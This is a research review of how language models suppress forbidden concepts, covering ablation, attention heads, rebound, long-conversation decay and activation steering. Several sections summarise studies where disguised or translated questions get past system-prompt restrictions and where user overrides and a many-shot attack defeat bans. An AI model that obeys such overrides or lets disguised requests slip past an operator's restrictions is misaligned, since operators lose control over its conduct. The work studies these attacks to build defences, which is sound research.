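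As a control, the researchers made an equally large change along the vector of a different concept from the same category. Failures rose only slightly, and significantly less than when they removed the implied concept, so the effect is specific to that concept rather than a result of general damage to the model. They needed this control because they had chosen items on which Claude rarely failed, and almost any disturbance was likely to increase failures.

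The paper's conclusion that the early vector is "required" for avoidance is a little too strong. Claude's failure rate was low to begin with. If it averaged 5%, a fivefold rise would take it to 25%, and Claude would still avoid France three times out of four. The representation clearly helps, but Claude can often avoid the concept without this part of it.

The finding that naming does not need the early vector is less secure. After the researchers remove "France", the croissants and the Louvre are still in the prompt, and later layers can infer France again. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found this kind of recovery in Ouro, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Removing a concept's direction during the second pass alone never changed the answer, because later passes restored the direction. They did not restore the wider J-space content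 when ten directions were removed instead of one. Claude does not loop, but its naming may also depend on early layers, with later layers better able to recover the concept for naming than for avoidance.

The order of the prompt may partly explain why Claude would need the concept when Gemma seems to manage by retrieving it less. Claude's prompt mentions the Louvre before the question, so Claude has probably inferred France by the time it reaches the instruction to avoid it. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", the "not" comes before "the capital of Spain" and can weaken the retrieval of Madrid from the start. The models also differ in ability. Gemma 3 12B repeated its original answer in about half of all cases, whereas the Claude experiment included only items that Claude got right. Using the original answer to decide what to exclude may be a better method that stronger models have learned.

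Claude's answer is also a single word, so the experiment tests whether the model needs the concept at all, but not whether it would have to keep the concept active while writing a whole description of Paris.

### How a model cancels a word it is about to repeat

The best-understood mechanism for holding back a word comes from GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of its attention heads, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10). Its main job is to stop the model from repeating words, which they illustrate with the phrase "All's fair in love and":

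1. Earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", because "love" has just appeared.
2. At "and", this prediction makes the head's query match the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends to that word.
3. The head then lowers the score of "love" as the next word, which leaves more probability for "war".

To see how little it takes, suppose that "love" has a score of 5 and "war" a score of 4, and ignore all other words. The softmax gives "love" a probability of e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁴) = 73%. If the head takes 2 off the score of "love", its probability falls to 27%, and "war" becomes the likelier word. (These scores are invented.)

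McDougall and colleagues confirmed the second and third steps from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the words in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to the word, that word is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. For 95.7%, a prediction of the word matches that word more strongly than any other. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text remained.

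The mechanism supports only a weak version of the argument that avoidance requires a representation. L10H7 can't act unless the model is already predicting the word, so the word must be represented at that moment, but it doesn't have to be represented in between. If prohibitions worked this way, a model describing a kitchen could write whole sentences without representing knives, and would represent them only where "knife" was about to come next. Heads could look the word up again each time because the instruction stays in the prompt.

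*Copy Suppression* shows that the head L10H7 lowers the probability of a word because the word has already appeared. *Don't Think of the White Bear* describes L10H7 as lowering the probability of words that a negation instruction has forbidden, but the examples in *Copy Suppression* are ordinary text without prohibitions, so they don't show this. The head could suppress "knives" after either "do not mention knives" or "mention knives", so copy suppression alone can't explain why a model responds differently to the two prompts.

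McDougall and colleagues also saw signs of related behaviour in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in the Pythia models. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identifies heads that lower the score of a repeated name in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and finds that models learn to copy the name before they learn to suppress it. One view is that such heads specifically suppress false statements in the prompt, but *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) suggests that their ability to single these out is limited, and considers whether they suppress copying from the prompt in general.

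Listing several answers, such as cities in a country, is a task closer to avoidance. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, found that the model first recalls all the answers and then suppresses the ones it has already given. The model therefore represents answers that it then leaves out. This method seems to take little computation, since the model can repeat the same recall at every step and only has to suppress a growing list of answers.

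### Attention heads under an explicit prohibition

Three studies looked for the attention heads that matter when a prompt does forbid something. The earliest, *Forbidden Facts* (2023), traced Llama-2's suppression of a forbidden word to 35 components: 28 attention heads and seven feed-forward networks. The most important heads lowered the forbidden word's score when they attended to it, but their attention wasn't specific to the word's position or meaning, and the heads differed considerably from one another. One head outside the group attended to the forbidden word more, and suppressed it more strongly, than one inside it. These results look more like a collection of rough heuristics than a component that detects the forbidden concept.

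*Don't Think of the White Bear* mainly studies distracting text after a ban, but it also tests each of the more than 1,000 attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers disabled the heads one at a time and measured how the forbidden word's probability changed. About 27% of the heads raised it, 30% lowered it, and the rest made no real difference. Most effects were tiny, and 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total rebound effect. The strongest suppressing heads were in layers 8–13 and the strongest amplifying heads in layers 12–17.

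These results are causal, but they concern the probability of a word. An amplifying head may just copy words from the prompt. It would then make "sheep" more likely after "Do not mention sheep", and it might do the same after "Mention sheep". To show that a head is part of the response to the prohibition, the researchers would have to disable it under both prompts and compare the effects.

Disabling heads one at a time can also understate their importance, because other heads may compensate. McDougall and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 Small when they disabled three heads that copy a name into the answer. Later heads made up for part of the loss. L10H7 and another copy-suppressing head accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they had less to suppress once the copying stopped.

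Ramnauth and Scassellati measured attention without disabling any part of the model. On average, the words for a concept received slightly less attention when the instruction prohibited the concept than when it said to include it, about 1.0% compared with 1.2%. They had expected the opposite. Some individual heads in Llama-3.1-8B did give those words more attention under the prohibition, with the largest increase, 6.8 percentage points, in L14H4.

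Word order could explain some of this difference. Only the prohibition ends with the concept, so an attention head that gives more weight to recent words would show the same difference.

The comparison with the unrelated prohibition was inconclusive. Attention to the concept's words averaged 1.04% when the prompt forbade that concept and 0.95% when it forbade something else. With only seven pairs, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.55). There were probably so few pairs because a prompt that bans flowers seldom contains words for a white bear.

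L14H4 ranked first here too, with 5.3 percentage points more attention under the direct prohibition (p = 0.006). But across the model's 1,024 heads, chance alone would produce about six p-values that small. Chance is a less likely explanation because the same head ranked first in both comparisons, although both use the same readings under the direct prohibition. L14H4 is a good candidate for further tests, such as disabling it to see whether the model then mentions the bear.

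Rana's results are a good reason not to infer a causal role from attention alone. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a strong tendency to produce the forbidden word, its attention to that word in the instruction was almost the same whether it then produced the word (1.1%) or avoided it (1.2%).

### Does this extend to "do not mention X"?

The best causal evidence that a model uses a concept to avoid it comes from the France experiment. The prompt never names France, so Claude has to infer it before excluding it. An instruction such as "Do not mention knives" names the forbidden concept, so the model has less to infer. It could instead rely on the word in the instruction or on a lowered probability of producing that word.

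Rana tested an explicit ban causally by replacing late-layer activations. Because each replacement covered the whole vector at the answer position, the result shows where the instruction's effect is located but not whether a representation of the forbidden concept produces it.

Rana's breakdown of the last layer suggests that the model may not need the concept in order to avoid it. Among prompts that strongly favoured the forbidden word, attention lowered the word's score by 1.2 when the model complied and by 0.8 when it did not. The feed-forward network raised the score by 9.7 when the model complied and by 12.4 when it did not. Compliance was therefore associated more with a smaller increase from the feed-forward network than with a larger decrease from attention. Yoon and colleagues found much the same for negated questions. Part of the difference follows from how the two groups are defined,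 as in Rana's other comparisons of them.

A model's need for the concept may also show only in answers longer than these. In the Taboo experiments, the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b kept to the rules in 97.4% of its descriptions when it could reason before answering and in 72.2% when it couldn't. With reasoning, its only violations were related forms of the forbidden words, never the words themselves. Reasoning lets a model write out the forbidden words and check a draft against them, which would be the kind of monitoring that Ramnauth and Scassellati have in mind, done in text. But it also gives the model more time to find a good description, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

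To test this directly, researchers could repeat the France experiment with a kitchen. They would tell a model to describe one without mentioning knives, then remove the "knife" vector from its early layers as it writes. They would have to leave the instruction's tokens alone, because a model that can't read what to avoid will fail to avoid it. As a control, they would remove the "fork" vector instead. If the model then mentioned knives more often than in the control, it must have been using the concept to avoid them. If it didn't, it was probably avoiding them in some other way, such as by making the word less likely or by describing the stove instead.

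## When does a suppressed concept return?

A model told not to mention knives may leave them out of its first description of a kitchen but mention one later. The ban can lose its effect as more text separates it from the answer. A user can ask about knives in other words or another language, and the model may not treat the request as covered by the ban. A later instruction can also contradict the ban. Researchers have mostly tested these situations separately, and have nearly always examined only the model's output.

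### A thousand tokens of filler

*Don't Think of the White Bear* reports the most direct test of how distance from the ban affects suppression. Each of its 5,000 prompts contains a topic, a ban on one word, and then up to 1,024 tokens of filler. One prompt is a request for text about farm animals that doesn't mention sheep, followed by a statement that cows and pigs are often raised for food. This is "semantic" filler, which stays on topic without using the forbidden word. "Syntactic" filler is grammatical text with little content, and "repetition" restates the surrounding text. After the filler, the researchers measured how likely nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, were to produce the forbidden word next.

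They ranked the prompts for each model by the length of the filler, from ℓ = 0 (shortest) to ℓ = 1 (longest). Their main measure is the surprisal difference

Δs(ℓ) = log₂ p(X | ℓ) − μ_base

where X is the forbidden word and μ_base is the average of log₂ p(X) over the longest 5% of fillers. A value of 1 bit means that the word is twice as likely as it is after the longest filler. The paper reads any positive value as ironic rebound, meaning that the ban has made the word more likely. A second measure, the suppression score, compares prompts with and without the ban at the same filler length L:

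S(L) = E[log p(X | neutral prompt, L) − log p(X | prompt with ban, L)]

Here a negative value counts as rebound.

The surprisal difference compares the ban with the same ban further back, so it doesn't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of mentioning the word. Language models tend to assign a word a higher probability shortly after it has appeared, so we would expect a positive value after any sentence containing "sheep". The suppression score does use a prompt without the ban, but that prompt doesn't contain the forbidden word either.

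Suppose "sheep" has a probability of 1/16 just after "Do not mention sheep" and 1/1,024 after the longest filler. The surprisal difference is −4 − (−10) = 6 bits. If the neutral prompt also gives "sheep" a probability of 1/1,024, the suppression score in bits is −10 − (−4) = −6. Both measures indicate a strong rebound. But if a sentence that mentions sheep without banning the word would have raised the probability to 1/4, the word is four times less likely after the ban than after the mention. Without that comparison, the experiment can show that the concept persists despite the ban, but not that the ban amplifies it.

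The paper's tables also don't support some of its claims. According to its abstract, rebound intensifies with longer distractors, but the surprisal difference is defined to average zero over the longest fillers. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and filler, the effect falls to half its peak at a load between 0.04 and 0.23, which is probably no more than a few dozen tokens because the filler lengths increase in powers of two. The regression includes terms for the length and type of filler, but the results tables give only the differences between models. The paper reports no values for the suppression score.

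Semantic filler causes the strongest rebound, and repetition the weakest, in only some models. The table gives the total effect for four models, calculated as the average surprisal difference in bits over all loads, with negative values counted as zero.

| Model | Semantic | Syntactic | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom 560M | 4.26 | 0.88 | 4.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.33 | 3.64 | 2.35 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2.83 | 2.58 | 0.31 |
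| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Semantic filler had the largest effect in five of the nine models, and repetition had the smallest in six. Even where semantic filler had the largest effect, the ban may not be the reason, because a passage about cows and pigs makes "sheep" more likely whatever the instruction was.

The paper also reports that the effect lasts longer in models that distinguish more sharply between neutral and negative text about a concept, with a correlation of about 0.44. With only nine models, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in four.

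The remaining effect is modest. In eight of the nine models, a forbidden word is clearly more likely soon after the model is told to avoid it than after a long stretch of other text, and most of the difference disappears quickly.

Rana tested the same questions with and without a ban and found that the ban usually lowers the forbidden word's probability. Rana's control prompt doesn't name the word either, so the two studies seem to conflict. The word's initial probability probably explains most of the difference. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the word a probability of at least 80% without the ban, the ban cut that probability by an average of 0.90 when the model complied and 0.19 when it disobeyed. When the word started below 20%, there was little to cut. The model still disobeyed on 62 of those 1,004 prompts, and on these the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41. An arbitrary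 noun such as "sheep" is nearly always improbable as the next word, so naming it can do little except raise its probability.

### Rules in long conversations

In conversations, the text between a ban and an answer includes more than filler. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in the role of an assistant debugging a web application. At the second turn, the model read a file with three formatting rules that required something and five that forbade something. At a turn between the 5th and the 25th, the user asked for a long summary of the incident, and a program checked it against the rules. The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 complied with five of the rules, with 30 trials per cell.

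| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 13 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use bullet points | 73% | 37% | 20% |
| Never use code blocks | 100% | 73% | 53% |
| Never use the first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, but only two of the four prohibitions in the table clearly decayed. The two that models often broke forbid things that a technical summary would normally contain. Qwen 3.5 397B also often missed a requirement, ending its summary with the required marker in only 23–47% of trials, depending on the turn. Gemma 4 31B kept every rule in all 178 trials of this version of the test.

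The ban on "however" may have held because the models had little reason to use the word. *StateWise* (2026), a study of rules that change during a conversation, found that models satisfied its forbidden-word rule in 94–95% of answers even when nobody had stated it, and so left that rule out of one of its measures. A ban on bullet points is different because models use them habitually. Rana found that compliance with single-word bans also depends on how likely the model is to use the word. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct broke the ban in 5% of samples when the word was improbable to begin with and in 44% when it was the natural answer. A word's absence after 25 turns is therefore weak evidence of lasting suppression unless the model had repeated occasion to use it.

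Earlier violations may also make later ones more likely. Once a model has used bullet points at turn 8, they stay in the conversation as an example to copy. Gamage acknowledges this and suggests a test that replaces the earlier answers with ones that follow all the rules, but didn't run it. The same tendency helps a model keep following requirements, because every answer that includes the incident number is another example to copy.

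Gamage's explanation is that the rules receive less attention as text accumulates. This remains a hypothesis because the study had access only to outputs, not to attention weights. Some results fit it. Adding about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions, with no extra turns of conversation, lowered Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point ban at turn 5 from 73% to 50%. But length alone doesn't explain the effect in two other models. When Gamage replaced the tool descriptions with similar ones about monitoring that didn't mention cloud operations, these produced 38% of the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B.

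*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations, again scoring only the outputs. Its rules, such as a request not to use pronouns, came from real conversations. The study excluded rules that models tended to satisfy without being told, so compliance is better evidence that the instruction had an effect than a count of missing words would be. When a single rule appeared in the first turn, accuracy fell by 26% on average by the last turn. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model, it fell by at most 12%.

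When the user replaced the rule with a new one partway through, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, although it then declined faster than before. A model can therefore still follow a rule it has just read, even in a long conversation. Accuracy declines either because the rule is further back in the conversation or because more answers have accumulated since.

These rules concern form and style, and *SEQUOR* excludes rules about content, so its numbers may not apply to a forbidden concept. Instructions to include a concept can also fade. In *DIAL* (2026), a model was trained to read a line naming a concept to include. When that line appeared only in the first turn, the model began to lose the concept at the second.

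### Other words, other languages

A ban on a concept works only as well as the model recognises the concept. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote 21 system prompts for *OffTopicEval* (instructions that a model's operator places before the conversation). Each confined the model to one job, such as answering questions about a bank or scheduling medical appointments. They asked general-knowledge questions that the model should have refused. For a harder version, another model rewrote each question to look like part of the job while keeping its content. The table shows refusal rates in English.

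| Model | Plain off-topic question | Disguised question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7% | 4.2% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may do better. Disguising the questions defeated some models almost completely and had no effect on others, so banning things by prompt doesn't inherently leave a model vulnerable to rewording. That vulnerability also has little to do with how well a model handles the plain questions, since Qwen3 235B refused nearly all of them.

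Qwen3 235B refused plain off-topic questions about 99% of the time in English, Chinese and Hindi, but Gemma 3 27B's refusal rate fell from 94% in English to 50% in Chinese and 63% in Hindi. The disguised questions evaded refusal less often when translated, perhaps because the disguise became less convincing. Qwen3 235B refused 62% of them in Hindi, more than twice its English rate, while still accepting 98% of the legitimate questions.

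Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, got much more consistent results across languages by separating the decision to refuse from the writing of the answer. Their system turns a set of forbidden facts, in this case about invented authors, into written refusal rules. A separate multilingual program checks whether a question is close to a forbidden topic, and a language model then determines whether one of the rules applies. The system refused 92–100% of the forbidden questions when they were paraphrased or translated into French, Portuguese or Russian. A simpler classifier did about as well on paraphrases but refused only 11–20% of the forbidden questions in Russian.

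Strictly speaking, nothing could have returned in this test. The models that made the decisions had never learned about the invented authors, so it measured only whether the system recognised a forbidden topic. Pan and Wang also say plainly that their method leaves any targeted knowledge in a model's weights. (Recognition is a problem for methods that do change weights as well: in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), models leaked "forgotten" answers on about 3% of plainly translated questions but far more often under adversarial English prompts.)

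In *OffTopicEval*, models also failed more often after a first failure. Lei and colleagues had models act as a human-resources assistant, gave them a disguised off-topic question they were known to accept, and then asked another off-topic question. Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. Mistral 24B still refused 99% of plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 93% to 29%. These results support the idea that models copy their own violations, but they don't prove it, because the first disguised question also stayed in the conversation and the researchers didn't test conversations in which the model had refused it.

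Adding a reminder after the user's question to go back to the system prompt raised Llama 3.3 70B's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%, while its acceptance of legitimate questions barely changed. Gamage recommends restating a ban at intervals but did not test it, so this result is better evidence for the practice. Reminders can also make a model too restrictive. With the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals of disguised questions rose from 37% to 94%, but its acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 97% to 57%.

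### When a later instruction contradicts the ban

A user may simply ask for what the system prompt forbids. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, tested this with 20 features of style, such as writing in capitals, adding hashtags or answering in Spanish. The system prompt told the model to avoid the feature and the user asked for it. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided the feature, how well it addressed the question, and how fluent it was, then took the harmonic mean

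3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

of the three scores a, b and c. A single low score pulls this mean down sharply. A fluent and relevant answer with two perfect scores gets only 0.6 if it scores 0.25 for avoidance.

The table gives the results for Gemma 3 12B. In the last column, the user also tried to override the ban explicitly. The bottom row shows activation steering for comparison.

| Method | User asks for the feature | User also tries to override the ban |
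|---|---|---|
| Ban before the user's question | 0.769 | 0.427 |
| Ban after the user's question | 0.815 | 0.171 |
| Activation steering | 1.104 | 0.870 |

Gemma 3 27B did worse than the 12B model under the override, scoring 0.275 when the ban came before the question and 0.135 when it came after. Wu and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better are also more likely to obey the instruction to ignore the ban.

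They then lengthened the context on Gemma 3 12B by inserting up to 200 question-and-answer examples that broke the rule, all before the final question. A ban at the start of the prompt became less effective as the number of examples grew, while a ban placed after the final question held up about as well as steering. Relevance and fluency scores did not get worse with more examples, so the decline was in the model's obedience to the ban.

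Each added example moves the ban further back and also shows the model breaking it, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance. Examples of the same length that gave the model no chance to break the rule would separate the two effects. The results are still consistent with those on restated rules, in that a ban is most effective when the model has just read it.

It is unclear why a late ban did worst under a direct override. The override included an instruction to ignore later instructions, which would explain the result, but the sample that Wu and colleagues print of their 200-example attack also contains such a line, and the late ban worked against that attack. With 20 rules and one model family tested, it is hard to say more.

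Models also often repeated a late ban in their answers before starting the task. If the ban were "do not mention knives", repeating it would put the forbidden word into the text even if the model then obeyed.

Pan and Wang's external check was much harder to override. Under two standard attacks that told the system to ignore its rules, it still refused 94–100% of the time, about as often as without an attack. The system classifies questions by topic, so the added instruction makes little difference.

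None of these experiments tests for the rebound that Wegner found in people. To test for it, a user would lift the ban and then give the model a task where the concept is natural, such as describing a bakery after a ban on bread. Researchers would compare the answer with answers from conversations that had never mentioned bread and from conversations that had mentioned it without banning it. In Wu and colleagues' work, users contradict a ban that is still in force, and without a matching request that has no ban, we can't tell how much of the feature the model would have produced anyway.

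### What a return reveals about the time before it

Suppose a user tells a model to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. Twenty turns later, the user asks how to prepare an onion, and the model's answer mentions a knife. Three different processes could produce this same answer. The concept of a knife may have stayed active at every token in between. It may have faded and then returned when the model attended to the original instruction, which is still in the conversation and contains the word. Or the onion alone may have evoked it, as it would have without the ban.

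The answer does show that the model could still produce the concept, which is expected because a prompt doesn't change the weights.

To tell these histories apart, researchers would have to measure the concept in the model's activations at the tokens between the ban and the concept's return, then compare the readings with those from the same conversation with a bare mention in place of the ban. None of these studies did this. Gamage, Canaverde and colleagues, Lei and colleagues, and Pan and Wang scored outputs in the tests described here. Wu and colleagues also scored outputs; they changed activations to steer the model but did not use them to track the concept. *Don't Think of the White Bear* disabled attention heads in one model but recorded the effect on the next word's probability. Rana recorded activations, but only at the start of one-word answers that came almost directly after the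 ban.

The copying experiments show that a concept can be available without being active. The open models whose average readings for bread stayed near the no-mention level could presumably still have written about bread in reply to the next message. Recording only when a forbidden word comes back would also miss the "silent" activity that Lindsey found in recent Claude models.

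## Does activation steering suppress a concept more deeply than a prompt?

Activation steering does not necessarily remove a concept from a model's activations, even though it acts on them more directly than a prompt does. A prompt changes activations only through the text it adds, whereas steering can set the component along a chosen direction to exactly zero. Users also generally find steering harder to override than a written ban. But when researchers have removed a direction and then looked for the same information again, they have often found it.

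One advantage of steering, in principle, is that it can act on a prompt that never mentions the concept. The instruction "Do not mention knives" puts the word "knives" into the text, where the model can attend to it.

### Subtracting, projecting out and clamping

Let h be an activation and u a concept vector for bread, scaled to length 1. Researchers use three main operations to push bread down:

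- **Subtraction** takes away a fixed amount α of the vector: h′ = h − αu.
- **Projection** takes away however much of the direction the activation contains: h′ = h − (h · u)u. Anthropic's researchers used this to remove "France" from Claude's activations.
- **Clamping** sets one SAE latent to a chosen value c, usually zero. If the latent has direction d and coefficient a, then h′ = h − (a − c)d.

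Suppose that bread has the direction u = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and baking has the direction (0, 1, 0). One activation contains 4 units of bread, 2 units of baking and 12 units of something unrelated, which makes h = (12, 4.4, 3.2). Another, (12, 0, 0), contains neither bread nor baking. The table gives the bread reading h′ · u for both. (The numbers are invented.)

| Operation | First activation becomes | Its bread reading | Bread reading of the other activation |
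|---|---|---|---|
| None | (12, 4.4, 3.2) | 5.2 | 0 |
| Subtract 3u | (12, 2.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | −3 |
| Project out u | (12, 1.28, −0.96) | 0 | 0 |
| Clamp the bread latent to 0 | (12, 2, 0) | 1.2 | 0 |

Subtraction leaves some bread in the first activation and pushes the bread reading of the second, which had no bread to remove, to −3. Projection sets the bread reading to exactly zero in both, but it damages baking, because the baking direction points partly the same way as the bread direction. Baking alone contributed 2 to the middle number, and projection leaves only 1.28. Clamping keeps baking intact, so some of the bread reading remains.

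The researcher also has to choose which layers and positions to edit. Wu and colleagues edit a single layer, such as layer 22 in Gemma 3 12B, normally at every token of the prompt and the answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, edit layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B at each token the model generates. In both cases, the layers before the edited one process that token as usual. If the edit covers only the answer, the activations at the word "knives" in the prompt also stay unchanged, and attention in any layer can still use them.

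### The same information in other directions

Projecting out a direction hides a concept from anything that reads along that direction, including the probe used to find it, but the model may store the same information elsewhere. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a minimal example. Suppose an activation stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one trained on the changed activations can read y from the second number.

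Jiang tested whether removing a probe's direction also removes the information the probe detects, using small models that had learned tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After projecting out the direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the first probe's. The information also survived when Jiang removed every direction the first probe used.

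A more thorough method is to train a probe, remove its direction, train another on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. When Jiang removed all these directions from two pretrained language models adapted to such tasks, their accuracy fell by 71% and 89% in relative terms. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. In some cases, removing only one direction had made the information seem useless to the model when it was essential.

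Jiang's tasks have exact right answers and are unlike avoiding knives, but the same logic applies. A second copy of the information could explain why Claude could often still avoid France after losing its "France" vector. Jiang also found that probes worked best several layers after the layer where removing the information did the most damage, so the layer where "knife" is easiest to detect may be a poor place to remove it.

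Question-answering experiments also suggest that concepts are spread over many directions. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, a Qwen model with an ordinary architecture kept 72% of its answers after the researchers removed the direction for the concept that the question was about. It kept 64% when they removed the ten directions that best described the activation, and 97% when they removed a control direction.

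Clamping can fall short in the same way. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 SAE latents associated with Llama-3.3-70B detecting that it had gone off topic and restarting its answer. Clamping all 26 to zero reduced the share of answers with such restarts only from 7.4% to 5.5%. Either other latents carried the remaining activity, or these 26 were only part of the mechanism.

### Can later layers rebuild a concept?

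A model that loses a concept may infer it again from clues still in the text, such as the croissants and the Louvre in the France experiment. In interpretability research, self-repair means that later parts of a model make up for the loss of an earlier part (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026).

The clearest measurement of a removed property returning comes from a model of astronomical data, not language. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) removed a measure of how spread out an object is, using a method that prevents any linear probe from reading the property. After one more attention step, a new probe predicted 90.9% of the variation in the property, compared with 91.2% without the removal. But the method guaranteed removal only from the average over all tokens, so individual tokens may have kept the information. The result also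 does not show whether the model computed the property again or formed a different representation of it.

*Stories in Space* (2026) measured happiness in a language model before and after steering. When the researchers steered a single layer using a probe's direction, the change vanished within a few layers and did not affect the model's behaviour. They attribute the disappearance to self-repair. When they steered a range of layers, the change lasted to the output.

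Some steering effects last longer. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), researchers added a vector at one layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one. If the model had already turned the vector into some other change, the effect on its answer would have survived the subtraction. In all fourteen cases, the effect disappeared unless the researchers subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama. The added vector was therefore still producing the effect many layers after it was added.

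The two studies' results may differ because they chose directions differently. The first used a probe's direction, which can reveal a concept even if the model doesn't use that direction. The second kept only directions that clearly changed the model's answers. Someone who wants to suppress the concept of knives should therefore check that the chosen vector changes the model's behaviour, and then check later layers for the concept.

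*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of what looks like repair is passive, meaning that nothing in the model responds to the damage. Suppose that an early component adds 10 to the score of an answer and a later one always subtracts 60% of whatever the early one added, leaving 4. Removing the early component also removes the 6 that the later one would have subtracted, so the score falls by 4 instead of 10, and the model appears to have restored 6 points. The study found this kind of link between components in a true-or-false task, and it may not explain why a concept returns in longer text.

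None of these experiments runs the most relevant test, which would steer a model away from knives while it describes a kitchen, then train new probes on later layers to check whether the model still represents knives. A fair comparison would apply the same method to a second copy of the model, using a prompt against mentioning knives that kept them out of its answers equally often.

### States that no prompt can produce

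Even if steering doesn't clearly erase more of a concept than a prompt does, it puts the model in a different state. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt can produce the activations that steering produces. "Non-surjective" means that some points in activation space do not correspond to any prompt.

The intuition is that a model accepts a limited number of prompts, and each produces one activation at a given layer and position. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Steering moves the activation away from one of these points, and the chance that it lands exactly on another is zero.

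The proof extends Nikolaou and colleagues' argument that different prompts give different activations. For model weights Θ, it defines

g(Θ) = |F(s′; Θ) − F̃(s; Θ) − v(Θ)|²

Here F(s′; Θ) is the activation that another prompt s′ produces without steering, F̃(s; Θ) is the steered model's activation on the original prompt s just before the vector is added, and v(Θ) is the steering vector. The function is zero only when s′ exactly reproduces the steered state. As in the earlier proof, the function is real-analytic, and Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which it is positive, so it is zero with probability zero when the weights are random. Because there are only countably many prompts, the probability that any of them reproduces the steered state is also zero.

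The steering vector depends on the weights too, because researchers usually compute it as a difference between the model's average activations. The proof covers this case. It even covers a vector designed to make the activation at one token match another prompt's, because the two sequences almost surely differ at the next token.

The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, weights that start random and are trained for a finite number of steps, and a vector added at every position. It does not cover quantisation, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory, although the researchers' experiments gave the same result on one heavily rounded model. It also concerns only exact matches and leaves open how close a prompt could come.

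Because of this last limit, the theorem doesn't show whether steering erases a concept. It would apply equally to a vector a millionth as long, which would leave the representation of bread practically unchanged, or to a vector that added the concept of bread. So a state that no prompt can produce may still contain the concept in full.

Experiments in the same paper suggest that a lot of information survives steering. On three small models, Mishra and colleagues compared the steered activation at each position with the activation that each token in the vocabulary would have produced there. None matched, and the distances were large. But when they picked the nearest token each time, they usually recovered the original prompt, sometimes with small errors.

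They also tried to produce the steered behaviour by giving Llama-3.2-1B up to 64 examples of it. With 32 or more, the model often behaved as if they had steered it, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. Similar outputs can therefore come from quite different internal states, so you can't tell from an output that avoids knives which kind of state produced it.

### How prompts and steering differ from token to token

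One reason for the difference is that ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, while a prompt affects some tokens more than others. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same answer through a model with and without an instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others.

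They measured how well steering imitates a prompt by the error

|Δ_prompt − Δ_steer| / |Δ_prompt|

where each Δ is the change to the activations. Doing nothing gives an error of 1. Suppose that a prompt shifts two tokens by 9 and by 1 in some direction, and steering shifts both by 5. The error is 0.44 at the first token and 4 at the second, where steering imitates the prompt worse than doing nothing would.

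When Heyman and Vandeputte steered one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the error was above 1 at that layer but fell below 1 in later layers, so the later layers partly moved the activations back towards those the prompt would have produced. They also trained a method that acts at all layers and adjusts its strength to each token. It matched a prompt's activations more closely than a paraphrase of that prompt did. It also scored higher than prompting at bringing a concept into Gemma 2 9B's answers, with 1.120 against 1.075 on a scale from 0 to 2. For formatting instructions, though, prompting that model worked 85.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the best version of their method. Shifting activations along one direction per layer seems too simple to reproduce the effects of some instructions.

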